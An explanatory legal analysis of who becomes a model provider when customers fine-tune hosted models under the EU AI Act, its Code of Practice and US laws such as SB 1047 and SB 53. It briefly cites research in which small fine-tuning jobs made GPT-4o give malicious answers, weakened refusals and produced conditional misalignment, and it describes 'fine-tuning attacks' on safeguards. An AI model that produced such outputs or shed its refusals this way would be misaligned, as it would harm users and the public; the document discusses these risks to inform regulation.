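A customer that counts as the modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models). The Commission took this idea from EU product law, under which a product that has undergone a major overhaul may count as a new product. The indicative threshold for a significant change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. A customer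 that became a provider this way would have duties covering only its modification.

In a separate Q&A about the guidelines, the European Commission wrote that companies that fine-tune a model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

### Applying both readings to the support firm

The Commission's rule on a model's lifecycle covers development "performed by the provider". Taken literally, this includes a hosted fine-tuning job, because the developer runs the training. Under another passage in the guidelines, a company that develops a model and first makes it available to a business in the EU is the provider of the model, and the business that builds it into a product may be the provider of the system. This also fits a hosted job, because the developer makes the finished variant available to the support firm, which builds it into an assistant.

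The choice of data favours the opposite reading. The developer runs much the same code for every customer, so the support firm's variant differs from a bank's because of the training file. Recital 109 of the Act reflects this by suggesting that, after a modification, the documentation should also cover "new training data sources", information that only the support firm can supply.

It also matters on whose behalf the training takes place. The developer arguably trains the model for the support firm, which pays for the job and decides what the model should learn. The Commission accepts in its answers to common questions that the company that trains a model may not be the one in charge of its development. Who had authority over the training must again be assessed case by case, and contracts are one factor.

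A developer could use this to argue that it is only a contractor. The argument is fairly good for a custom project, such as the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI's engineers built with SK Telecom, because the customer ordered a particular model and helped shape it. It is weak for self-serve fine-tuning, where the developer is hardly working under the customer's authority, since it decides which options to offer and can reject the customer's training file or shut down the fine-tuned model.

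The support firm's name, which users of the assistant see, is the name of a system rather than a model. The variant's own ID contains the name of the base model, but users never see it. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS considers a similar case, in which a company sells a chatbot under its own brand after modest fine-tuning, and concludes that the company is the provider of the system only.

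Branding would matter more under a proposal in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Philipp Hacker, professor of law at the European University Viadrina, and Matthias Holweg, professor of operations management at Oxford. They would extend to AI models the Article 25 rule that a company takes over the provider's duties when it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system. A firm called Prompt Company that gave its staff a GPT-4 tool named "PromptCompany-GPT" would then become a model provider without training anything. It could avoid this by choosing a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT". This distinction is strange, because Article 3(3) covers trademarks as well as company names, and "UnicornGPT" could be a trademark.

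The branding argument would be stronger if the support firm sold the variant as a model, for example by letting other software companies build on it through an API under the firm's name. CMS's conclusion seems right for an assistant that contains a fine-tuned model.

These facts favour treating the developer as the modifier in an ordinary self-serve fine-tuning job. The best argument against this is that the customer chooses the data, but the Commission's footnote gives that choice no special weight.

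It is less clear who the provider is when a cloud company runs the fine-tuning. If the support firm fine-tunes GPT-4.1 mini on Microsoft's Foundry platform, OpenAI is the original provider but Microsoft runs the job. If Microsoft runs it on OpenAI's behalf, the variant is still OpenAI's model. If Microsoft acts for itself or for the customer, Microsoft might be a downstream modifier. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer that uploads its model to somebody else's repository remains the provider, so hosting a model doesn't by itself make a company the provider. But Microsoft also changes the model, and the guidelines contain no example with three parties.

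### The compute test

Suppose a regulator decided that the support firm was the modifier after all. The firm would then have to compare the computation in its fine-tuning job with a third of the computation in the original training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A standard approximation for language models is

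C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens that the model trains on, including repeats. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to run the model and four more to work out how the weights should change.

Developers of closed models don't usually publish N, so assume that the base model has 100 billion weights. With three passes over its 10 million tokens, the support firm trains on 30 million tokens:

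C ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This figure is for full fine-tuning. Training an adapter takes about a third less computation, because it doesn't require working out changes to the frozen weights.

The support firm probably can't finish the comparison, because it doesn't know how much computation the developer used for the original training. To estimate it, the firm would need the number of weights and training tokens, or the number of chips and how long they ran. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of compliance professionals, lists this lack of information as one of the practical problems with the test.

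The Commission has a fallback for modifiers in this position. If the original model is one with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold becomes a third of that number, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². (The Commission normally regards a language model as general-purpose once its training passes 10²³ FLOP.)

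The support firm's fine-tuning job would have to be roughly 185,000 times larger to reach the threshold for a systemic-risk model, and about 1,850 times larger to reach the threshold for any other model. To reach the higher threshold, the firm would have to train on 5.6 trillion tokens, which would cost more than $9 million even at the lowest price Microsoft advertised in May 2026.

Two details could raise the total a little. First, the support firm may fine-tune the same variant repeatedly, and *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up. Orrick advises companies to keep count. If the support firm ran the same job every week for a year, the total would still be only about 1/3,600 of the higher threshold. Second, the Commission also counts the computation used to generate synthetic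 training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model with a trillion weights wrote 10 million tokens of example answers for the support firm, that would add about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and roughly double the total for one job.

The fallback can set a stricter limit for a customer that doesn't know how much compute the developer used than for one that does. For a base model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a third of the true figure is 3.3 × 10²⁵, ten times the fallback. This makes no difference to the support firm, but it might to a company that trains on a very large scale.

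#### Small jobs with large effects

The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. The training set that made GPT-4o give malicious answers to harmless questions had fewer examples than the support firm's file. A post on Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that institutions have fine-tuned open-weight models on fairly small datasets and quickly seen a material effect on their capabilities.

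The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could treat a customer as a provider after a much smaller fine-tuning job. It would still have to show a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and weakened refusals don't fit easily under any of these. A model that starts to write malware on request after fine-tuning could probably write it before. Systemic risk fits best, because removing refusals from a model that can already help someone make a biological weapon increases the danger to the public even if the model gains no new capabilities.

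But the Commission doesn't seem to want this result. Its Q&A on the guidelines equates the "exceptional circumstances" with cases above one third. In the guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that computation is an imperfect proxy and that few modifications may meet the criterion today. It calls the test forward-looking and may revise it as customers use more computation.

So the support firm is not a model provider on either reading, but the developer's position depends on who modified the model. If the developer did, it is responsible for the variant as part of its own model. If the customer did, the guidelines leave a gap in responsibility for the variant.

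### Who answers for smaller changes

Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a modification complies if it is too small to create a new provider. If no one has to, no one updates the model's documentation after fine-tuning, even though training on new data can give the model new biases and risks. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible even when someone else made the change, with a possible exception where the customer markets the modified model under its own name or trademark.

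The Commission's explanation of the threshold gives this inference some support. The Commission shifts duties to the modifier above one third partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. That suggests the original provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. Research on fine-tuning makes this doubtful as a general rule, because some of the most surprising changes came from small datasets. Still, a developer that cannot predict how a file will change its model can train the variant and test it before giving the customer access.

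The silence may also mean that the Commission accepted that small changes would go undocumented, since it wanted most companies to be able to adapt models without regulatory work. For open-weight models, this is the more realistic reading. Meta can't describe what a hospital in Lyon did to its copy of Llama, and the Act doesn't oblige the hospital to tell Meta. Orrick recommends that developers use contracts to get the information they need, but this works only where the developer has a contract with the customer and can enforce it.

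A host already has much of that information, so Orrick's inference places a much lighter burden on the developer of a closed model than on Meta. It leads to the same result as the weights-control footnote. If the Commission adopted Orrick's view, a developer would gain little by denying that it was the modifier.

### The case for making customers providers

Hacker and Holweg think more companies should become providers when they fine-tune. They wrote about the Commission's consultation draft, but the one-third figure they criticise is also in the final guidelines. They accept that the Act could be read as imposing no model duties on a company that fine-tunes, since Article 25 mentions only high-risk systems, but they reject that reading for three reasons.

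They argue that it makes no sense to put the duties on the original provider, which often will not know about the fine-tuning. They also note that recital 109 refers to "value chain obligations", and argue that there would be no value chain if only the original provider could have duties after a modification. Finally, they point to a gap in protection. A company could train a systemic-risk model on hate speech, and nobody would have to evaluate the much riskier chatbot that resulted. The company would have no duty to do so because it isn't a provider, and the original developer would have none because it didn't do the training.

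The premise about knowledge holds for open-weight models, such as Hacker and Holweg's example of Meta's Llama 3.1, but not for their other example, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Customers fine-tuned GPT-4o on OpenAI's platform or Microsoft's, so the host knew about every job. At most, OpenAI may not have known the details of jobs on Microsoft's platform. A host may not understand what a customer's data will teach the model, but it still knows about the fine-tuning and has reason to ask the customer for information.

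If the host is the modifier, the gap in protection also closes, because the hate-speech variant would be part of the host's own model and the host would have to include it in its continuing risk assessment. The argument from recital 109 is the only one that applies to hosted fine-tuning at close to full strength, and it shows only that some modifiers can have duties. The Commission accepts this but disagrees about how many modifiers have them.

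Hacker and Holweg's own test keeps the one-third threshold but adds "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong because of the modification. If the scan finds major risks, the company becomes a provider even if the fine-tuning job is tiny. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the scan, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. They also consider a model that falsely accuses someone of a crime because its fine-tuning data contained news reports about similar accusations. In their view, the company should count as a provider because that risk was visible in the data. An archive of support conversations containing customers' names and complaints might raise a similar concern, unless the company removed those details first.

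This test fits the evidence on fine-tuning better than a count of operations does. Hacker and Holweg cite the research on emergent misalignment as a reason not to assume that small jobs are harmless. But the same research reveals a weakness in their scan. Under the scan, a company looks at its data and considers the consequences, yet the most troubling results involve data that looked fine. Finding such changes requires testing the finished variant, and for risks unrelated to refunds, the host can do this more cheaply and with better tools than the support firm.

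Elsewhere in the article, Hacker and Holweg similarly argue that the Commission should treat coding models as general-purpose models, because the developer is the most technically able to add safeguards and can usually do so at the lowest cost. They write that it is more efficient for one company to act at the source than for a thousand to act downstream. A company that hosts fine-tuned models is in much the same position, because it can build one test for dangerous requests and run it on every variant.

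Their case for involving the customer is better on how the product will be used. They propose that the developer test the base model under general conditions and the customer test the adapted model in its intended setting. Research on conditional misalignment, which general test questions can miss, supports this. But the customer can run such tests without being the model's provider. The support firm could be required to run them under the Act, as the provider of the assistant, or under its contract with the developer.

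### How settled the answer is

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could disagree with the Commission about who modifies a model in a hosted job, the one-third threshold, or whether recital 97 allows such a threshold. It could rule only if a case reached it, such as a developer's challenge to a fine for failing to assess a customer's variant.

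The guidelines matter in the meantime because the Commission bases its enforcement of these rules on them. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary page on its website. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them. A test case may therefore take a while, since disputes that end in discussion don't produce judgments.

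Provider status also doesn't determine who pays when a variant harms someone. The guidelines interpret only the AI Act, not the EU's liability laws. Hacker and Holweg want anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act to also become a manufacturer under product liability law. A customer would then have much more to lose from being classed as a provider.

Endal and colleagues describe two ways for a company to handle the uncertainty. It can act as though any adaptation might make it a provider and keep documentation from the start, or it can assume that it isn't one unless the model's behaviour or risks clearly change, and be ready to defend that view. The first approach takes very little work for the support firm. The training file, a note on where the conversations came from and what the firm removed from them, and the token count of each job are most of what it needs to show that it stayed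 below the threshold. The firm should save its own copies of these records, because the host may delete its copies when it retires the model.

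## What the EU rules require of the developer and the customer

Most of the AI Act's duties for a hosted variant fall on the developer if regulators treat the developer as the party that modified the model. The support firm has duties too, but nearly all of them come from selling an assistant to the public and would apply even if it had never fine-tuned anything. The Act was written for whole models rather than fine-tuning services, so working out what a developer must do about one customer's variant takes some interpretation.

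### Documentation and copyright

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model for regulators, inform the companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

According to the European Commission, the documentation for regulators covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. The provider must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Fine-tuning on the support firm's conversations adds data and another round of training, and it may change the test results. If the variant is legally the same model as its base, the developer has to account for these changes in the documentation.

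A complete file on each of several hundred thousand variants would not be useful. Annex XI to the Act, which lists what the documentation must contain, leaves room for something shorter, because the information need only be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A developer could reasonably describe the fine-tuning service as a whole: the training methods on offer, the settings customers can change, the checks on their files, and how much test variants differ from the base model. It could also keep a record of each job in case the AI Office asks about a particular variant.

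The support firm is one of the companies the developer must inform without being asked. The information includes the model's intended tasks, the uses the developer accepts, the technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. It should let the firm understand what the model can and cannot do, but test results for the base model are a poor guide to the fine-tuned model. If the documentation lists a 95% refusal rate for dangerous requests to the base model, the firm will naturally assume that its assistant refuses as often. The developer should at least warn customers that fine-tuning can lower that rate. If it tests each variant before release, it could pass on the results.

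The copyright policy must explain how the developer identifies and respects copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. For the base model, this depends largely on how the developer collects web pages. But a customer's upload might contain a rival's manuals or a newspaper's archive, and the developer can't tell from the file whether the customer had permission to use them. The Act doesn't require the developer to check every work, so a rule that customers may upload only what they have the right to use, backed by a procedure for complaints, is probably enough.

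### Whether customers' data belongs in the public summary

The developer probably does not have to publish anything specific about the support firm's archive, though the Commission's instructions are not entirely consistent on this point.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must fill in. The summary must cover data from all stages of training, expressly including fine-tuning. The form has sections for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web pages, user data, synthetic data and other data.

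The section on user data excludes "customer data to fine-tune models for specific purposes", which exactly describes the support firm's archive. Such data might still belong elsewhere in the summary, because the same sentence excludes data that users license commercially to the provider, and that data goes in another section. Neither the section on private datasets nor the catch-all section at the end excludes fine-tuning data.

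The purpose of the summary favours leaving the archive out. The Commission wants copyright owners and others with legitimate interests to be able to enforce their rights, and a publisher gains little from learning that an unnamed software firm trained a private variant on questions about invoices. Including the archive would also lead to an absurd result. The Commission expects each version of a model with different training data to have its own summary, which covers the data used to fine-tune it and links to the original model's summary. Taken literally, this would require a host to publish hundreds of thousands of summaries on its website, mostly about variants that only one company can use.

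Even under the stricter reading, the provider would not have to disclose the firm's conversations. For a private dataset that isn't publicly known, the provider gives only a general description of the media, the nature of the content and the language. A cautious developer could cover all its customers in one entry, stating that businesses train private variants on their own text, some of which contains personal data. This would take little effort compared with the risk of a fine for an inadequate summary, which the European Commission puts at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

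If the developer also uses the firm's conversations to improve the model it sells to everyone, it should report them like any other training data, because they no longer serve only one customer's specific purpose.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on. These duties continue after release. They may not apply to many of the models customers can fine-tune today, since several are small.

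A developer can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. A developer that hasn't signed the Code has to tell the European Commission how it intends to comply instead.

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with Article 55. The chairs who led the drafting expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and gave OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models it would cover. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. An assistant that misstates a refund policy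 creates none of these risks, even if it misleads many customers.

#### Fine-tuning, staged access and later changes

The Code treats fine-tuned versions as versions of the same model. A developer's risk assessment must cover all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, copies of them with few or no safeguards, and any versions in wide use. A variant of a leading model that no longer refuses harmful requests could therefore fall within the assessment even if only one customer uses it.

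Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and it lists "fine-tuning attacks" as one of two examples. The developer must take into account how it distributes the model. If it sells fine-tuning, any customer could use that access to weaken the safeguards, so the developer needs either stronger safeguards or tighter control over who can fine-tune. It must also test whether the safeguards withstand such attacks. Separately, its evaluators must find out what a capable misuser could do with the model, and the Code suggests fine-tuning the model as one way to do this.

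The Code gives staged access as an example of a safeguard, so developers can choose others. Under staged access, a developer might give API access only to customers it has vetted, then admit more as it learns how the first customers use the model. Microsoft's approval of each customer for GPT-5 fine-tuning fits this description, whatever its reasons.

Before releasing a model, a signatory prepares a report for the AI Office explaining why the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as further training that materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must complete the update and a full risk assessment before putting the change on the market. For its most capable models, it must normally also send an updated report at least every six months.

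#### Whether testing the base model is enough

To satisfy the Code, a developer that sells fine-tuning must do more than test the base model, but it doesn't need to run a full assessment of every variant.

The main argument for testing only the base model is that testing every fine-tuned variant would take too much time and effort. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, far longer than a small fine-tuning job takes. The Code also calls for effort in proportion to the risk, and lets developers rely on earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Most customers will never produce a variant with dangerous capabilities that the base model lacks.

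However, the base model may be safe to release partly because it refuses dangerous requests, and fine-tuning on ordinary business data can weaken those refusals. An earlier assessment is no longer appropriate if it relied on refusals that the variant doesn't reliably make. The Code covers a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, so a developer can't dismiss this problem by showing that the variant has gained no new capabilities.

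A better approach would be to assess the fine-tuning service before opening it for a particular model. The developer would train test variants on ordinary business data and on deliberately harmful data, with its usual screening switched on, and see how bad the results were. Each customer's variant would then get a short automated test. The Code already provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations at points the developer chooses, and the end of a fine-tuning job is an obvious one. A full assessment would be needed only if a customer's variant did much worse than the test variants, or if the developer introduced a new training method, such as reinforcement fine-tuning.

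The Code also relaxes some requirements, including external testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed. This could help with harmless variants, but the developer must run benchmarks and must not know of any difference in safeguards that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk. Given what researchers have found about fine-tuning, a developer would struggle to claim this for a variant that nobody had tested for refusals.

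#### Incidents and security

When a model contributes to a serious incident, the Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A signatory has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

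If someone used the support assistant to write malware, the support firm might find out before the developer does. Signatories must therefore tell such firms how to report incidents. The developer then has to investigate which outputs led to the harm and why the model produced them, which is difficult without the variant. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but the Code has no such rule for the variant's weights. A host that deletes variants when it retires a base model should keep any that are under investigation.

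The Code's security commitment calls for a register of every device and location where the developer stores unreleased weights. Full fine-tuning creates another copy of the whole model to protect, whereas an adapter doesn't. The commitment doesn't apply to models less capable than one anyone can download, so it may not cover some older models that customers can still fine-tune.

### If the customer becomes a model provider

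A customer that became a provider would have duties only for its modification. Under *Recital 109*, it could meet them by adding to the existing documentation. Its public summary would name the base model and describe only the data used for the modification.

Even this could be difficult on a hosted platform, because the customer would need information from the developer about the training code and the computation used.

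### The customer's duties for its product

As the provider of the assistant, the support firm must follow Article 50. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Paul, Weiss, summarising Commission guidelines from July 2026, warns that a notice buried in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough. If the assistant can also act on its own, such as by contacting a bank about a missing payment, it must disclose whom it is acting for, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

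Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The duty falls on the support firm, but only the host can use one common method of marking text, which slightly adjusts the model's choice of words as it writes. The firm can attach a label to each message, but the label disappears when someone copies the text. Since the Commission doesn't expect any single technique to be enough, the firm will probably need the host's help.

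The developer and the firm may also answer to different regulators. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The support firm built its assistant on another company's model, so a national authority will normally supervise the assistant.

#### High-risk uses

The firm's duties would grow considerably if it used the variant for something the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Answering questions about invoices isn't on the list, but deciding which customers may pay in instalments might be. Paul, Weiss points out that a company fine-tuning a general-purpose model for one of these uses may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It doesn't matter how little computation the fine-tuning took.

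The 2026 amendments specify what suppliers must give the company. If it turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly prohibiting anyone from converting its system to high-risk use. A separate rule requires suppliers of AI models to agree in writing with the high-risk system's provider on the information and technical access that provider will get. This rule has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk use, though a customer that breaks such a prohibition is unlikely to get an agreement. Regulators can fine companies that break either rule.

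A developer should also be careful about how it advertises fine-tuning. Under draft Commission guidelines that Paul, Weiss describes, a general ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service won't keep a system out of the high-risk category if the developer's examples or marketing point towards those uses. For example, a developer that offers recruitment as a sample project could have its system classed as high-risk even if its terms prohibit that use.

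The amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Customers of hosted fine-tuning may not keep the exemption for long, because hosts retire their base models, and moving a recruitment tool to a new model could well count as a significant change.

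### The rules applied to the support assistant

The table assumes that the developer counts as the modifier and that the assistant only answers written questions about invoices, refunds and accounts.

| Duty | Developer | Support firm | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Accounts for fine-tuning in the model's documentation | No duty | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before that date |
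| Information for companies building on the model (Article 53) | Explains the model's abilities and limits, ideally including the effects of fine-tuning | Receives the information | Same |
| Copyright policy and public summary (Article 53) | Covers uploads in its policy; at most describes customers' data in general terms | No duty | Same |
| Systemic-risk duties (Article 55), if the model qualifies | Assesses the fine-tuning service, checks variants, reports incidents and protects the weights | No duty, but should tell the developer about incidents | Same |
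| Telling users that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | No duty for this product | Builds a clear notice into the assistant | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking generated text (Article 50) | No duty for this product, but may need to help | Makes sure that software can detect the text as AI-generated | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk rules (Article 25) | Don't apply to this use | Don't apply to this use | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |

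### The ban on sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general-purpose systems if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A customer that uses a system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make such material.

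The ban hardly affects a text-only support assistant, but it matters for hosts that let customers fine-tune image models. A customer could train one on photographs of a colleague, for example. The provider of a general-purpose system is responsible only for what people can produce "without requiring significant technical modification", and the regulation doesn't define that phrase. A host might argue that fine-tuning is a significant modification. The argument would be more convincing for an open-weight model that someone fine-tuned on their own hardware than for a service in which the host itself offers the fine-tuning.

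The European Union's amending regulation lists possible safeguards in its recitals, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance through a platform, may also need to follow up cases of misuse. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a host would be unwise to rely on them alone. Filters that run separately from the model keep working even when a customer changes the model's weights.

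### Liability for injuries

The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the "manufacturer's control" and then sells it becomes a manufacturer. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes it, or authorises or consents to someone else making it. A developer that sells fine-tuning both authorises the modification and carries it out, so the support firm probably wouldn't replace it as the manufacturer of the model. The developer also couldn't escape liability merely by showing that the defect arose during fine-tuning. It might argue that it never consented to a job that broke its rules, but that argument is weak if it accepted the file and ran the training. The support firm would still be liable as the manufacturer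 of the assistant, and where both companies are liable, an injured person can claim the full amount from either. The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A user who only loses money because the assistant misstated a refund policy would have to rely on other laws.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has had the power to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. For the year before that, it had promised to assume good faith from companies that had signed the Code but not yet fully implemented it.

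In July 2026, Paul, Weiss described investigations by the Commission, two British regulators and Ireland's data protection authority into AI-generated sexualised images, such as those made with X's Grok. None of them concerned hosted fine-tuning. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, so its views on fine-tuning may first appear through a change in how a host tests or documents variants, rather than through a fine.

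## Who counts as the developer under US laws and bills

US laws and bills on advanced AI would rarely treat a customer that fine-tunes a closed model on the developer's platform as the model's developer. They differ more in how they treat the company that hosts the fine-tuning. SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, would have made the original developer responsible for almost every fine-tuned variant. Later laws require reports about the most powerful models and barely address variants. No federal statute covers the subject, and none of these laws or bills has a rule specifically for fine-tuning that one company runs for another.

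### SB 1047's thresholds for fine-tuning

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass-casualty attacks. It defined the developer as whoever performed the initial training of a "covered model", either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing covered model on a large enough scale.

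Until 2027, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered a model trained from scratch if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A fine-tuned model would have been a covered model in its own right if its base was covered and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That computation threshold is 30% of the threshold for original training, close to the one third in the European Commission's guidelines. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation thresholds, but the bill kept the $10 million condition.

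The support firm's job uses about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations and costs about $51 at the lowest price Microsoft advertised in May 2026. A job had to pass both the computation threshold and the cost threshold. This one would need 1.7 million times as many operations to reach the first and about 200,000 times the cost to reach the second.

Under SB 1047, fine-tuning below the bill's thresholds produced a "covered model derivative". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the category also included unmodified copies, copies changed after training in ways other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The bill barred developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer stayed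 responsible for any fine-tuning below the thresholds.

Even above those thresholds, a customer of hosted fine-tuning might not have become a developer. The host runs the training, so on a literal reading the host performs the fine-tuning and would have been the developer of both the original covered model and the new one. The customer could have been the new model's developer instead only if a court treated the host as the customer's contractor.

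Using an adapter would not have changed the result, because a copy of the model combined with other software was also a derivative. The committee's analysis defines fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to more data, so a host could argue that using an adapter isn't fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights alone.

According to Mowshowitz, the state attorney general could have sought fines only if a developer's violation caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Otherwise the remedy was a court order. A host that let customers fine-tune a covered model without checking whether they could remove its refusals would therefore have risked a court order, but a fine only if its failure led to a critical harm.

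This burden was reasonable for a host but much heavier for a company that publishes its weights. SB 1047 would also have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in a later analysis. A host already has that ability, but Meta can't shut down downloaded copies of Llama.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The objection is fair for a small model trained from scratch on dangerous material, but weaker for fine-tuned variants, because the bill covered every variant of a covered model, however small the fine-tuning job.

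### Frontier models in California and New York

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of cost. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced its text. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

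Both laws count later training as well as the original run. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53's compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. New York's definition, as set out in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, limits these changes to those "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and California's uses the same phrase.

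Having a frontier model fine-tuned does not make the support firm a frontier developer under California's definition, which depends on how much computation a person used or intends to use. If a developer used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the original model, the fine-tuned variant embodies slightly more than that, and one could argue that the firm has trained a frontier model. But the firm's own job accounts for less than a five-millionth of the threshold. New York amended its act to match California's more closely, so its courts would probably reach the same result.

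When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's own platform, the developer can naturally be said to "apply" the fine-tuning. On that reading, the job's computation counts toward the developer's total, which it barely changes. More usefully, the variant remains the developer's frontier model.

SB 53 gives the developer few duties for a customer's fine-tuned model. It requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents and to publish a report before they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. It doesn't define "substantially modified", but the legislature is very unlikely to have meant every customer's fine-tuning job. A variant of a very capable model that no longer refuses harmful requests would be more likely to qualify, but the host would have to test the variant to find out whether it still refuses them.

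"Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These include risks of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York now uses the same revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

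Many of the models that customers can fine-tune today may fall outside SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Several are small and may have been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the base model is below that threshold, neither the developer nor the customer has any duties under either law for the fine-tuned variant.

An older California law, AB 2013, is more likely to affect the support firm. The preamble to the California Legislature's *SB 53* summarises AB 2013 as requiring the developer of a generative AI system that Californians can use to post documentation about its training data online. The duty also applies to substantial modifications of a system, which include fine-tuning that materially changes how the system performs. AB 2013 treats a company that makes such a modification for public use as a developer. The support firm would probably be a developer under AB 2013, though it is far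 from being one under SB 53, and would have to post a general description of its archive of conversations.

### Colorado's test of substantial modification

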